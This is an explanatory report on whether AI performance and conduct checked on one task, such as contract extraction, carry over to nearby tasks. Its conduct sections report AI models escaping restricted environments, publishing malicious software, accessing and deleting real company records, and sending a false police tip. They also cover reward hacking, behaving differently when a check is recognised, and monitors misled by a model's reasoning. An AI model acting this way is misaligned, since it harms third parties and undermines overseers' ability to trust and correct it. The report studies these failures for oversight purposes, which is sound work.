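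To support the claim that people would do better, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes rather than scores from people who did the same tasks. Some of the mistakes, such as writing lines that don't rhyme for a rhyming poem, look odd for someone who can explain the rule. But even a person who knows the definition of a psychological bias can find it hard to decide whether a Reddit post shows it.

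They also simulated a stricter test, in which a model had to define a concept and then recognise several examples before they credited it with understanding. This only modestly improved its chance of getting ten further questions right. Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, though, since a model that is right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. The study already showed signs of change. When models judged their own examples, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. However, o3-mini did much worse on another automatic test, in which it wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers.

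The contract company can avoid this problem simply by asking the system to extract terms instead of explaining them. If the system clearly explains how the invoice date differs from the delivery date, that is weak evidence that it will pick the right one when it reads a contract.

### From tidy tests to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. Real jobs often depend on earlier conversations or unwritten knowledge. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, could do in that time. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Maintainers also rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

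Prices are a poor guide to difficulty in paid work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, METR found no significant relationship between what a job paid and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. That model is old, but an overseer who hands over only the cheapest jobs should still not assume that a system does those best.

Models from late 2026 still fail most attempts at some realistic office tasks. On the professional workbooks in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), the best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored about 77% on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind the maintainers' study, according to Stanford HAI. This comparison does not isolate the effect of messiness, because spreadsheets and software differ in many other ways. Progress is also fast. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points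 above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

According to Stanford HAI, robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in one software simulation but complete only about 12% of real household tasks. The two figures cover different robots and different tasks.

### Improvements that spread to other tasks

*Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise*, a paper from the software company Salesforce, describes a set of 225 easy questions that still trip up AI models. One is a version of the puzzle about taking a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river, in which the boat has room for all of them. Two leading models gave the usual series of crossings, although a single crossing would have been enough.

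But scores on the set rose by about 30% with the arrival of reasoning models, best known for their gains in mathematics and programming. Salesforce suggests that these models can check their work before answering. On a reworded riddle about Thanksgiving and Christmas, o3-mini identified the change but still answered incorrectly, then answered correctly when set to reason for longer. The newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so the gain doesn't prove that training in mathematics improved the answers to riddles. The models are now old, but the results are still evidence that a general habit, such as checking an answer against the question, can help across tasks that look unrelated.

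Stanford HAI reports that, in a study of more than 18,000 generated videos, Google DeepMind's video model Veo 3 could simulate floating objects and solve mazes without training on those tasks. Videos of ordinary scenes presumably teach a model a good deal about how objects move, which would help with both. The result does not show that Veo 3 does either task reliably.

The mathematics problems with new numbers had even more in common with the originals, since the whole solution method stayed the same. Success seems to carry over best when the second task can reuse what produced success on the first. An overseer usually can't see what that was. The real riddles and their altered versions looked almost identical, but a memorised answer was useful only for the real ones.

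### What these tests can prove

Sometimes a drop shows that the first result was misleading, not that an ability failed to carry over. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model in Huang and colleagues' study, solved 32.3% of the original problems from a public training set but only 7.3% of their easy variants. On problems from the matching test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the easy variants. The model had probably memorised many of the training problems and had little underlying ability that could carry over. The contract company faces less risk of being misled this way because its contracts are private, although some suppliers may use published templates.

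The choice of tasks also limits what the studies can show. Fascendini and colleagues needed riddles so well known that models might have memorised them, and Salesforce collected questions that people find easy and models get wrong. Such tasks are good for discovering how models fail, but they don't show how often performance on two neighbouring office tasks would differ this much, and the typical drop is probably smaller.

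Faulty questions add further noise. Kutakh and Golsefid took their grade-school problems from GSM8K, and Stanford HAI says that 42% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. But its chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means that 42% of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty. That would be a much smaller problem, though a few bad questions could still matter when a model fails only 2% of the time.

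People's scores can drop too. They scored 30 points lower on the real riddles than on the altered ones, and they would presumably also find the problems that break the usual method harder. A drop that people share shows that the second task is harder, not that AI fails in a strange way. An overseer needs a fresh check whether or not people share the drop, but a manager can often foresee a shared drop from experience with staff, while a drop that only the AI shows may come as a surprise.

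### German contracts and termination clauses

The evidence most strongly supports a fresh check when a task looks familiar but the usual method no longer works. A switch from text to images or a chain of added steps is also a good reason to check again. New names, numbers or wording are much weaker reasons, at least with current models.

On this evidence, the system's ability to find payment terms is likely to carry over to German contracts, because German is a widely used language with plenty of training text and the method stays the same. But the language studies measured translation, not finding the right term in a contract. The colleague in Munich should still check some German contracts, especially scans and clauses with early-payment discounts or unusual start dates. If the German contracts arrive as scans and the English ones were digital text, the company is changing the format as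 well as the language.

Moving to termination clauses looks like the smaller step because the language and the contracts stay the same, and there is some evidence that performance is similar. Onit's specialised model, which Lincoln and colleagues tested alongside the general ones, scored 0.882 on payment terms and 0.887 on termination clauses, but 0.750 on the length of notice.

However, the lawyer's check may never have tested whether the system can recognize that a clause is missing, which matters for termination. Nearly every supplier contract specifies when to pay, but many give neither side a right to terminate without a reason, and the correct answer for those is that there is no such clause. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) tested an extraction system on 102 contracts and recorded how often it returned text for a clause that wasn't there. The system never did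 so in the 19 contracts without a governing-law clause, but it did in 42 of the 73 without a clause allowing termination without a reason. In contracts that had that termination clause, it found about 90% of the relevant text.

Another system might do far better. Golsefid's models were good at noticing missing information, though only in mathematics problems. Lincoln and colleagues chose contracts in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, so missing clauses were fairly rare and their scores can't settle the question. Even on these contracts, about 31% of GPT-5.4's extractions across all fields did not match the lawyers' labels, partly because of differences in format.

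The company therefore has more reason to recheck the system on termination clauses than on German payment terms, even though its staff would find German much harder. The lawyer's check on termination should include contracts with no termination clause and contracts that spread the answer over several clauses.

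## Whether good conduct on one task carries over to another

A system may report a termination clause in a contract that has none because it can't tell that the clause is missing, or because it can tell but answers anyway. The second is a failure of conduct, as are cutting corners, exceeding its permissions and misreporting what it did. The fourth premise is that good conduct, like ability, carries over from the audited task to a nearby one.

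### Too much or too little of a tendency

A tendency, unlike an ability, can be too strong for the task as well as too weak. An email asking a supplier for more time to pay can fail because it is so blunt that the supplier takes offence, or because it promises a larger order that nobody approved. If l and u are the lower and upper limits that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues set for each task, a system whose tendency has strength θ succeeds with probability

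P = A · σ(s(θ − l)) · σ(s(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The steepness s is a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is a basic steepness and r is half the distance between the limits, so the curve falls faster when the acceptable range is narrow. The factor A equals 1/σ(sr)², which makes the curve peak at 1 halfway between the limits. If having too much of the tendency never does harm, the upper limit u is infinite, the second curve equals 1, and the formula becomes the one for ability.

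Suppose the email calls for a level of readiness to make concessions between −1 and 1, and a is 1. In this model, a system at 0 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds 57% of the time, and one at 2 succeeds only 7% of the time. Success at extracting payment terms doesn't depend on this tendency, so all three systems could pass the lawyer's check equally well.

The team measured four tendencies: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering beyond one's knowledge. For each, it wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that wrong answers would reflect the tendency rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 estimated the limits for each question, and the team then found the θ that best explained a model's right and wrong answers.

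The researchers also instructed 12 models to show each tendency at seven strengths. For 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the instructed and measured strength was at least 0.9. An overseer who rewrites a system's instructions for a new task may therefore also change its tendencies.

So far, knowing about tendencies has improved predictions only slightly. On six existing benchmarks, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues compared a predictor that used only the abilities each question demands with one that also used the question's limits for three tendencies. Given one success and one failure from a benchmark it had not trained on, the second predictor told them apart correctly about two more times in 100 than the first. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, it was not clearly better. The models are old, and the benchmarks were question-and-answer tests.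 The team expects tendencies to matter more when a system acts over many steps or deals with people, as it would when writing to suppliers.

### Differences between models and between situations

When a system can act over many steps, researchers can count how often it breaks the rules. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model monitor reads the record of each run to find such cases. UK AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

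A model with a low average rate of cheating can still cheat often in one scenario. Suppose a test has 25 scenarios with the same number of runs in each, and a model cheats in 0.8% of all runs. It might cheat in 0.8% of the runs in every scenario, or in 20% of the runs in one scenario and none in the other 24.

In September 2026, Anthropic published separate rates for eight of its models in three simulated scenarios. The first was a security exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Its rate is the share of runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second was ordinary technical work, such as software engineering, that a model could not finish without breaking out of its restricted environment. The third gave models the chance to attack a copy of Hugging Face, a site that hosts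 AI models and datasets.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempted escape in technical work | Attack on the copy of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
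| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The rate of severe harm in the security exercise ranged from 12% to 82% across the eight models, but anyone who had seen only the third scenario would have passed them all. Claude Mythos 5.1 looked safest in the second scenario, yet it did severe harm in a third of the security exercises. The rank correlation between the first two columns is exactly zero, compared with a median of 0.73 between the ability benchmarks that Epoch AI studied. Eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, and they all come from one developer.

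The rates are probably higher than in normal use, because an AI auditor adapted each scenario to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also warns against relying on the exact order of the models, which depends on details of how the auditor works.

### Exercises that reached real systems

Anthropic built these scenarios after its models had attacked real organisations. In July 2026, it reported three such incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, and it added a fourth in September. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

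Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information on its practice target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

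These exercises require persistence in breaking into machines, which is badly wrong outside them. In terms of the propensity model, the models' tendencies had not changed when the acceptable range did.

Anthropic reran the models from points partway through the incidents, editing what they saw to find out what would have made them stop. Adding a registration record for a business several years old only slightly reduced how often Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the company, from 69% of reruns to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in most of those reruns the model only read pages. A firm statement in the instructions that access was prohibited reduced it to zero.

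Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Good conduct in a single run can also be luck. In the third incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs.

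Anthropic then gave newer models the record of each of the first three incidents, up to a key decision, and let them take one more step. Claude Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident and almost never in the research model's incident. The three situations were similar by most standards, since the same company had built all the exercises and each involved a similar temptation. Claude Mythos 5.1 was much more consistent, holding back about 75–85% of the time in each. A model that continues another model's work may not behave as it would on its own, so these figures are only a rough guide to how Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tend to behave.

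In a further incident, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. At that rate, five runs in a row would all look clean about 31% of the time. The rate is also far higher than three incidents in 141,006 runs. The two figures come from different tests, and many of the 141,006 runs may have given the model no reason to leave its exercise, but the contrast shows how much a misconduct rate depends on the situations tested.

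Anthropic thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to break into anything. That is plausible, but milder misconduct has occurred in less aggressive settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, using link shorteners to get past limits on its web access, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that Claude sent a false tip through a police website about unsolved murders, and that the harm was small because a spam filter, which was unrelated to the model's conduct, stopped the tip before it reached detectives.

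### How habits spread in training

Conduct depends heavily on the situation, but habits can still spread far beyond the tasks on which a model learned them. OpenAI points to research in which models trained to misbehave in a narrow way, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Some gave harmful advice or deceived people.

Much of this research concerns reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers a 2025 Anthropic experiment on a model trained in real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

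Claude Opus 4.8 never attacked the copy of Hugging Face, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs (interval about 26% to 52%).

Good conduct can also carry over to other tasks. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits, and their conduct improved across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Claude Mythos 5 and continued its training in two ways, one with more exercises on appropriate boundaries. In some of these exercises, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic then scored each version from 1 to 10 (worst) on how far it twisted evidence to justify its preferred action. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 with the extra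 exercises, and to 4.1 in the version that Anthropic released.

In theory, reinforcement learning should also spread some habits across tasks, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one of them gets reinforced about 1% of the time, while a habit that works on all of them, such as figuring out what the grader rewards and providing it, can get reinforced every time. The general habit can therefore become more common than the trick even if it was much rarer at the start.

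*Physics of RL* works through this idea in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by about the same factor. The result describes what training selects for in this model, and it does not show how likely a particular commercial model is to seek reward.

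The spread of habits supports the fourth premise only if a good habit produced the pass. A system that tries to do what the company wants and a system that tries to please its checker would both extract the 60 payment terms correctly, because the lawyer compares each one with the contract. They could differ on the email, where the second system might invent a cash-flow problem if the manager rewards persuasive drafts without verifying the reasons they give. To tell the two systems apart, the company needs a task on which pleasing the checker and doing the job properly lead to different results.

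### When a system recognises a check

If a system behaves better when it recognises a check, a clean record is better evidence of how it behaves under observation than of how it behaves at work. Suppose it recognises 90% of checks and always behaves well on those. Only the remaining 10% can reveal misconduct, so sixty clean checks put a bound of about 49% on the rate of misconduct in unrecognised situations, compared with 4.9% if it recognised none of them. If the system recognises every check, the clean record puts no bound on that rate.

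Anthropic found a sign that Claude Mythos 5 is sensitive to who will see its answers. When asked about its actions afterwards, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Recognizing that a task is simulated can also make conduct worse. In the simulated security exercises, Claude Mythos 5 did severe harm only in runs where it had described the situation as at least partly fake. In 76% of those runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the computer systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Since it was in a simulation, the results may overstate how often it would do the same in situations it believed were real. They are still worrying, because in the PyPI incident the model described the real internet as simulated.

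A system's own account can mislead the checker even when there is no recognisable test. Anthropic has collected cases in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. In the PyPI incident, an automated monitor that could read the model's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as unreal. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic gave it only the actions and their results. But reasoning can also contain the only clue. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not mentioned the harm itself.

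The contract company has an advantage over a developer here. If the lawyer samples real work the system has already finished, the system has little chance to tell which contracts she will check. It could much more easily recognise an email to an invented supplier as a test.

### Work that nobody can check

The fourth premise is most demanding when people can't judge a task's results even afterwards. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what AI systems would need before people handed them virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing the risks of AI and making strategic decisions.

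The AI systems must not be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own goals against the people they serve. They must remain open to correction by some group of people. They also need "broad alignment", which means faithfully pursuing people's interests on huge, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check well and which are far from anything people could have checked in training or testing. Finally, they need the judgement to do this work well, including in areas that give little feedback.

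Redwood Research hopes that the first systems, if good enough though not perfect, would improve their own alignment and judgement, and then those of their successors. It suggests deferring only to systems slightly above the minimum ability for the work, partly because less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. It is fairly confident that such a self-improving process exists but unsure how hard starting one would be.

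One objection is that no sample of tasks could establish broad alignment. An error bound applies only to the kind of work sampled, and here no sample, however large, includes the work that matters most, because nobody can grade it. Redwood Research simplifies the problem by assuming that others have dealt with scheming and with systems that behave differently in tests, although it says that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty.

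Recent experience supports the objection. Anthropic's extensive pre-release tests did not predict the 2026 incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no in-scope solution. It has since added one but expects other gaps to remain, because the range of conditions in which a model might misbehave is vast.

The objection is correct if establishing alignment means proving it by sampling alone. Other evidence can still count for or against alignment, such as how developers trained the system, what researchers find inside it, and what monitoring catches during use. None of this evidence was decisive in the incidents. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training, and its analysis of the models' internal workings gave only weak evidence about whether the models believed what they wrote.

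Redwood Research also describes a more modest step of deferring fully to AI on some tasks while keeping control of the others. It expects this to matter well before anyone defers on everything. The contract company is making this kind of decision, which doesn't require broad alignment because a manager can read an email and judge most of its content.

### The email to the supplier

The 60 contracts are weak evidence about how the system would behave when writing to a supplier. When working on them, the system had no authority to exceed and nobody to persuade. If every contract stated a payment term, it also never faced a task it could not honestly finish, the condition that brought out the worst conduct in the simulated exercises.

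The company should therefore test the system on emails that it can't complete within its instructions. The supplier's address might be missing while the files contain one for a company with a similar name, much like the coincidence that misled Claude Opus 4.7. The supplier might already have refused more time, or might agree only in return for a larger order that the manager has not approved. In each case the system should stop and ask. The test cases should come from real correspondence where possible, so that they don't look like tests, and the manager should read each draft before reading the system's summary of it.

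The instructions should state limits outright, for example that the system may ask for 15 more days and may offer nothing in return. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped completely when its instructions ruled out an action, but ignored a hint that implied the same limit. A limit in the software is safer still, because a system that can only save drafts can't send one by mistake. It should have no other way to send messages, though. When Anthropic simulated a filter that blocked dangerous actions, Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real company, but Claude Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again.

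If the system handled 60 of these difficult emails without a fault, the upper bound on its error rate for such emails would again be 4.9%, about 60 times the rate at which the company could stop reviewing emails. The manager would still have to approve each email before it goes out, because nobody can take back an offer once the supplier has relied on it.

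## Capability maps that predict success on untested tasks

So far, the company has judged how near tasks are by what they have in common. A capability map is any model or chart that replaces this judgement with measurement, using results on tested tasks to predict success on untested ones. In the most developed kind, researchers rate how much of each ability a task requires (its demand levels), estimate how much of each ability a system has (its ability profile), and compare the two.

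Prunty and colleagues explain the idea with a high jumper. An athlete who has cleared 85% of attempts may have been jumping over low bars, so that success rate is of little use for predicting whether they can clear three metres. If we know that the athlete's limit is two metres, we can predict failure without a trial.

Demands can also separate tasks that look alike, such as sets of mathematics problems that people cite as evidence about whether AI can reason. One small DeepSeek model correctly answers nearly all the grade-school problems in GSM8K. It gets 61.8% on the easy half of a set of Olympiad problems and 13.3% on the hard half. Problems in the hard half more often require reasoning at level 4 of 5, which is about where this model starts to fail.

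### Rating tasks and systems on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) introduces a map called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. The team wrote 18 rubrics for scoring tasks, each on a scale from 0 (the ability isn't needed) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as finding information in a text, logical reasoning, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and understanding what other people think. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person.

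The levels are meant to rise in equal steps. A task is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would have a 95% chance of including someone who could do it, which means about 3 people in 1,000 could do it. At level 1 the group is 10 people, so about one person in four could do the task.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items on every scale, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the items and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

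To estimate a system's ability on one scale, the team groups the items by their level on that scale and leaves out any item that demands a higher level on another. It then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the system's success rate at each level. The ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, an older open-weight model, the estimate for knowledge of natural sciences was 4.3.

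The model's estimated ability of 4.3 is based on a test where it answered 62% of the items correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would have lowered its score to below 40% but left the ability estimate at 4.3. The main advantage of an ability estimate over a benchmark score is that it doesn't depend on the mix of questions.

An ability of 4.3 means that the model fails half of the items at that level. The contract company could stop reviewing extraction where the error rate drops below about 0.85%. The demand level at which that happens depends on the steepness of the curve as well as the ability. With a steepness of 1, as in the standard testing model, it is 4.8 levels below the ability, which in this case is off the bottom of the scale. With a steepness of 3, it is 1.6 levels below. Some weak models never reach that error rate, because they fail a share of items even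 when the demands are close to zero.

### How well demands predict success

To predict success, the team trains a separate classifier for each system instead of using the ability profile. The classifier is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. It estimates the probability that the system will succeed on an item from the item's 18 demand levels and the chance that guessing would fail.

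The main measure of these predictions is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the classifier gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the system got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

AUROC measures only how well the predictions rank successes above failures. A classifier that gave every success a probability of 52% and every failure 51% would score 1. The team therefore also reports calibration error. To calculate it, they group items with similar predictions, compare the average prediction in each group with the share of items the system got right, and average the gaps.

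In the preprint of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested the classifiers on 15 language models in three ways. They held back random items from familiar tasks, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks. They compared the demand ratings with two alternatives that work directly from the text of the question, a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success and a classifier based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Each cell gives AUROC and then calibration error, averaged with more weight on the stronger models:

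| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.81 / 0.03 |
| Withheld tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.74 / 0.05 |
| Withheld benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.69 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.11 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked items as well as the demand ratings did. The ratings had a clear advantage on withheld benchmarks, where the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The *Nature* version has almost the same averages: 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747. (Two table captions in its supplement swap withheld tasks and withheld benchmarks, apparently by mistake.)

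Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure seems to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B. On withheld benchmarks, it was 0.83 and 0.82.

The *Nature* supplement compares the full map with a tougher baseline, a classifier trained only on GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On withheld benchmarks, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.70. The full map scored only about 0.05 higher, but its calibration error was less than half as large.

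The map also did worst on reasoning models. When the team withheld whole benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Across the six reasoning models, the map averaged 0.70 and the single difficulty rating averaged 0.69. Zhou and colleagues attribute the sharper fall mainly to a shortage of hard items. The best models succeeded fairly often even at level 5, so the classifiers had few of their failures to train on.

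### What the scores are worth to an overseer

An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one correct and one incorrect result, the classifier rates the incorrect one as safer a quarter of the time. Suppose the contract system gets 5% of results wrong on some mix of new tasks, and the company wants to leave the safest-looking results unreviewed as long as fewer than 0.85% of them are wrong. If the risk scores for correct and incorrect results follow bell curves of equal width, the company could leave about half of the results unreviewed with an AUROC of 0.84, but only about 16% with an AUROC of 0.75.

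Even at 0.75, the map would help the company use its review time better. Reviewing the riskier-looking half of the work would catch about 82% of the errors, compared with 50% for a random half.

But the company would probably do worse than this. Supplier contracts are more alike than ADeLe's items, which range from simple date arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics, and similar items are harder to rank.

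Calibration is a bigger problem. On withheld benchmarks, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Some predictions will be closer than that, but an overseer who sees a prediction of 99% can't tell from the map whether the true figure is 99.5% or 96%, and only the first would justify unreviewed extraction. With errors of this size, the map can help the company decide which task to test next, but it can't replace the test.

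### A map of workplace tasks

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues released the Cambridge pipeline, an attempt to apply this method to ordinary jobs. They wrote rubrics for 18 basic capacities that employers take for granted in people, such as working memory and planning, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash use them to rate about 19,500 benchmark items. The two models hardly agreed on two of the capacities, so the team dropped those. It merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because the ratings for many of them rose and fell together across the items.

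The team estimates a system's abilities with measurement layouts, a statistical method that gives a range of plausible levels for each ability instead of a single figure. For each ability k that an item needs, the system has a margin m_k, which is its ability minus the demand. The method combines the K margins into one number:

z = α − (1/τ) · log[(1/K) · Σ e^(−τ·m_k)]

The probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and α is a constant. The parameter τ sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When τ is close to 0, z is the average margin, so abilities compensate for each other. When τ is very large, only the weakest ability counts.

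Suppose a system exceeds one demand by 3 and falls short of another by 1, and α is 0. It succeeds 73% of the time if abilities compensate fully, and 27% of the time if only the weakest ability counts. With τ at 1, the value the team chose, it succeeds 42% of the time.

Prunty and colleagues chose a τ of 1 using simulated systems. They invented 20 ability profiles, generated test results from them, and checked how well the method recovered the profiles. At that value, the true and estimated levels correlated at 0.84 on average across the eight dimensions. But they used the same formula to generate and analyse the results, so this shows only that the method works if the formula is right. They leave to future work whether abilities combine this way in real tasks.

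When the simulations profiled each system alone, the method recovered the system's relative strengths well but its overall level hardly at all (a correlation of 0.12), because a generally better system and an easier test would produce the same results. When the team estimated one shared constant for all the systems, the correlation rose to 0.98. The contract company would therefore need results from several systems to learn how good its own is overall.

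The team profiled six models from Google and OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest. All six did best on factual memory, language and social understanding, and worst on planning and on reasoning about objects and actions. This ordering depends partly on how the rubrics define their levels, since level 4 on one scale isn't necessarily as hard as level 4 on another. Some of the highest scores are extrapolations, because the battery has no items at level 5.

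To describe their work, 410 employees in six kinds of job each picked their five most important activities from a list of 18. For each activity, they chose the five capacities that mattered most and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by these points.

Prunty and colleagues describe these suitability scores as comparative and recommend using them to choose tasks for pilots. The scores are not probabilities of success, and they don't measure whether a system meets the level that a task demands. An employee might give reading 60 points both for copying out "45 days" and for working out a payment date from a definition and three amendments. The system would get the same reading score for both, although it might always succeed at the first and often fail at the second.

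The scores are more useful for comparing systems than for comparing tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second, because employees gave most of their points to the same few capacities whatever the activity. The scores could help a company choose a model, but they are of little use to the contract company, which has already chosen one and wants to know what other tasks to give it.

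### Maps discovered from data

ADeLe and the Cambridge pipeline start from abilities that people defined in advance. Another approach infers the abilities from test results. Given a table of many models' scores on many tasks, a statistical method can search for a few hidden factors that explain the scores. It assigns each model a level on each factor and each task a weight on each factor. Multiplying a model's levels by a task's weights and adding the products should roughly give that model's score on that task. Researchers call such a map low-rank because it summarizes all the scores with a few numbers per model and per task.

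Nobody has to decide in advance which abilities exist, and the factors can predict missing scores in the table, such as the contract system's score on German contracts, if several other models have been tested on them. But the method can't predict performance on a task that no model has tried, whereas a rubric can be applied to that task immediately.

In a note urging others to adopt its own method, the ADeLe Team objects that the factors found depend on which models are in the sample. One analysis found three factors in language models' abilities, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. These analyses also detect only abilities on which models differ. If every model in the sample can read a clause, reading will not appear as a factor. An ability that every model lacks will not appear either, and that omission is more dangerous for an overseer.

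The team also argues that AI systems can't both be jagged and have only one to three underlying abilities. This argument is weaker, because a single factor can explain all the differences between jagged models, as in the earlier example of four invented models.

A third approach, *EvalTree* (2025), sorts test items into a tree in four stages. A language model first writes a short description of the capability that each item tests. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers. A clustering method groups similar items and repeatedly splits each group into smaller ones. Finally, a language model summarizes each branch. The system's success rate on each branch shows where the system is weak.

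The lawyer's 60 contracts could go into such a tree, but the branches would soon become too small. If ten of the contracts offer an early-payment discount and the system got them all right, the upper bound on its error rate for that branch is still 26%. Searching many branches also produces false alarms. Suppose the system has a 5% error rate on everything, and the tree has 30 separate branches of ten items. There is a 29% chance that at least one branch will contain three or more errors and look like a weakness.

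A tree also covers only what the test already contains. Active methods are meant to go further by choosing or inventing the next item. Adaptive tests pick items whose difficulty is close to the system's estimated ability, since those are the most informative. A language model can make up new tasks, try them on the system and follow up on surprising results. This may uncover weaknesses nobody thought of, but it can't show how common they are in real work, because the search targets unusual cases.

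Experts can also place systems on a map without test results, as they do for the OECD's AI capability scales. This is quick, but it relies on their impressions of what the systems can do.

### The five contract tasks on an invented map

Suppose the company makes a map with four abilities: finding information, noticing that something is missing, business and legal judgement, and understanding other people. It rates each task on each ability from 0 (not needed) to 5 (very hard). In tests, the contract system's abilities measure 5, 3.5, 4 and 4, in that order. The last two columns show its predicted success, first if only the weakest ability counts, then if stronger abilities fully compensate for weaker ones. Both predictions use a steepness of 2 and ignore abilities the task doesn't need.

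| Task | Finding | Missing | Judgement | People | Weakest counts | Full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English payment terms | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
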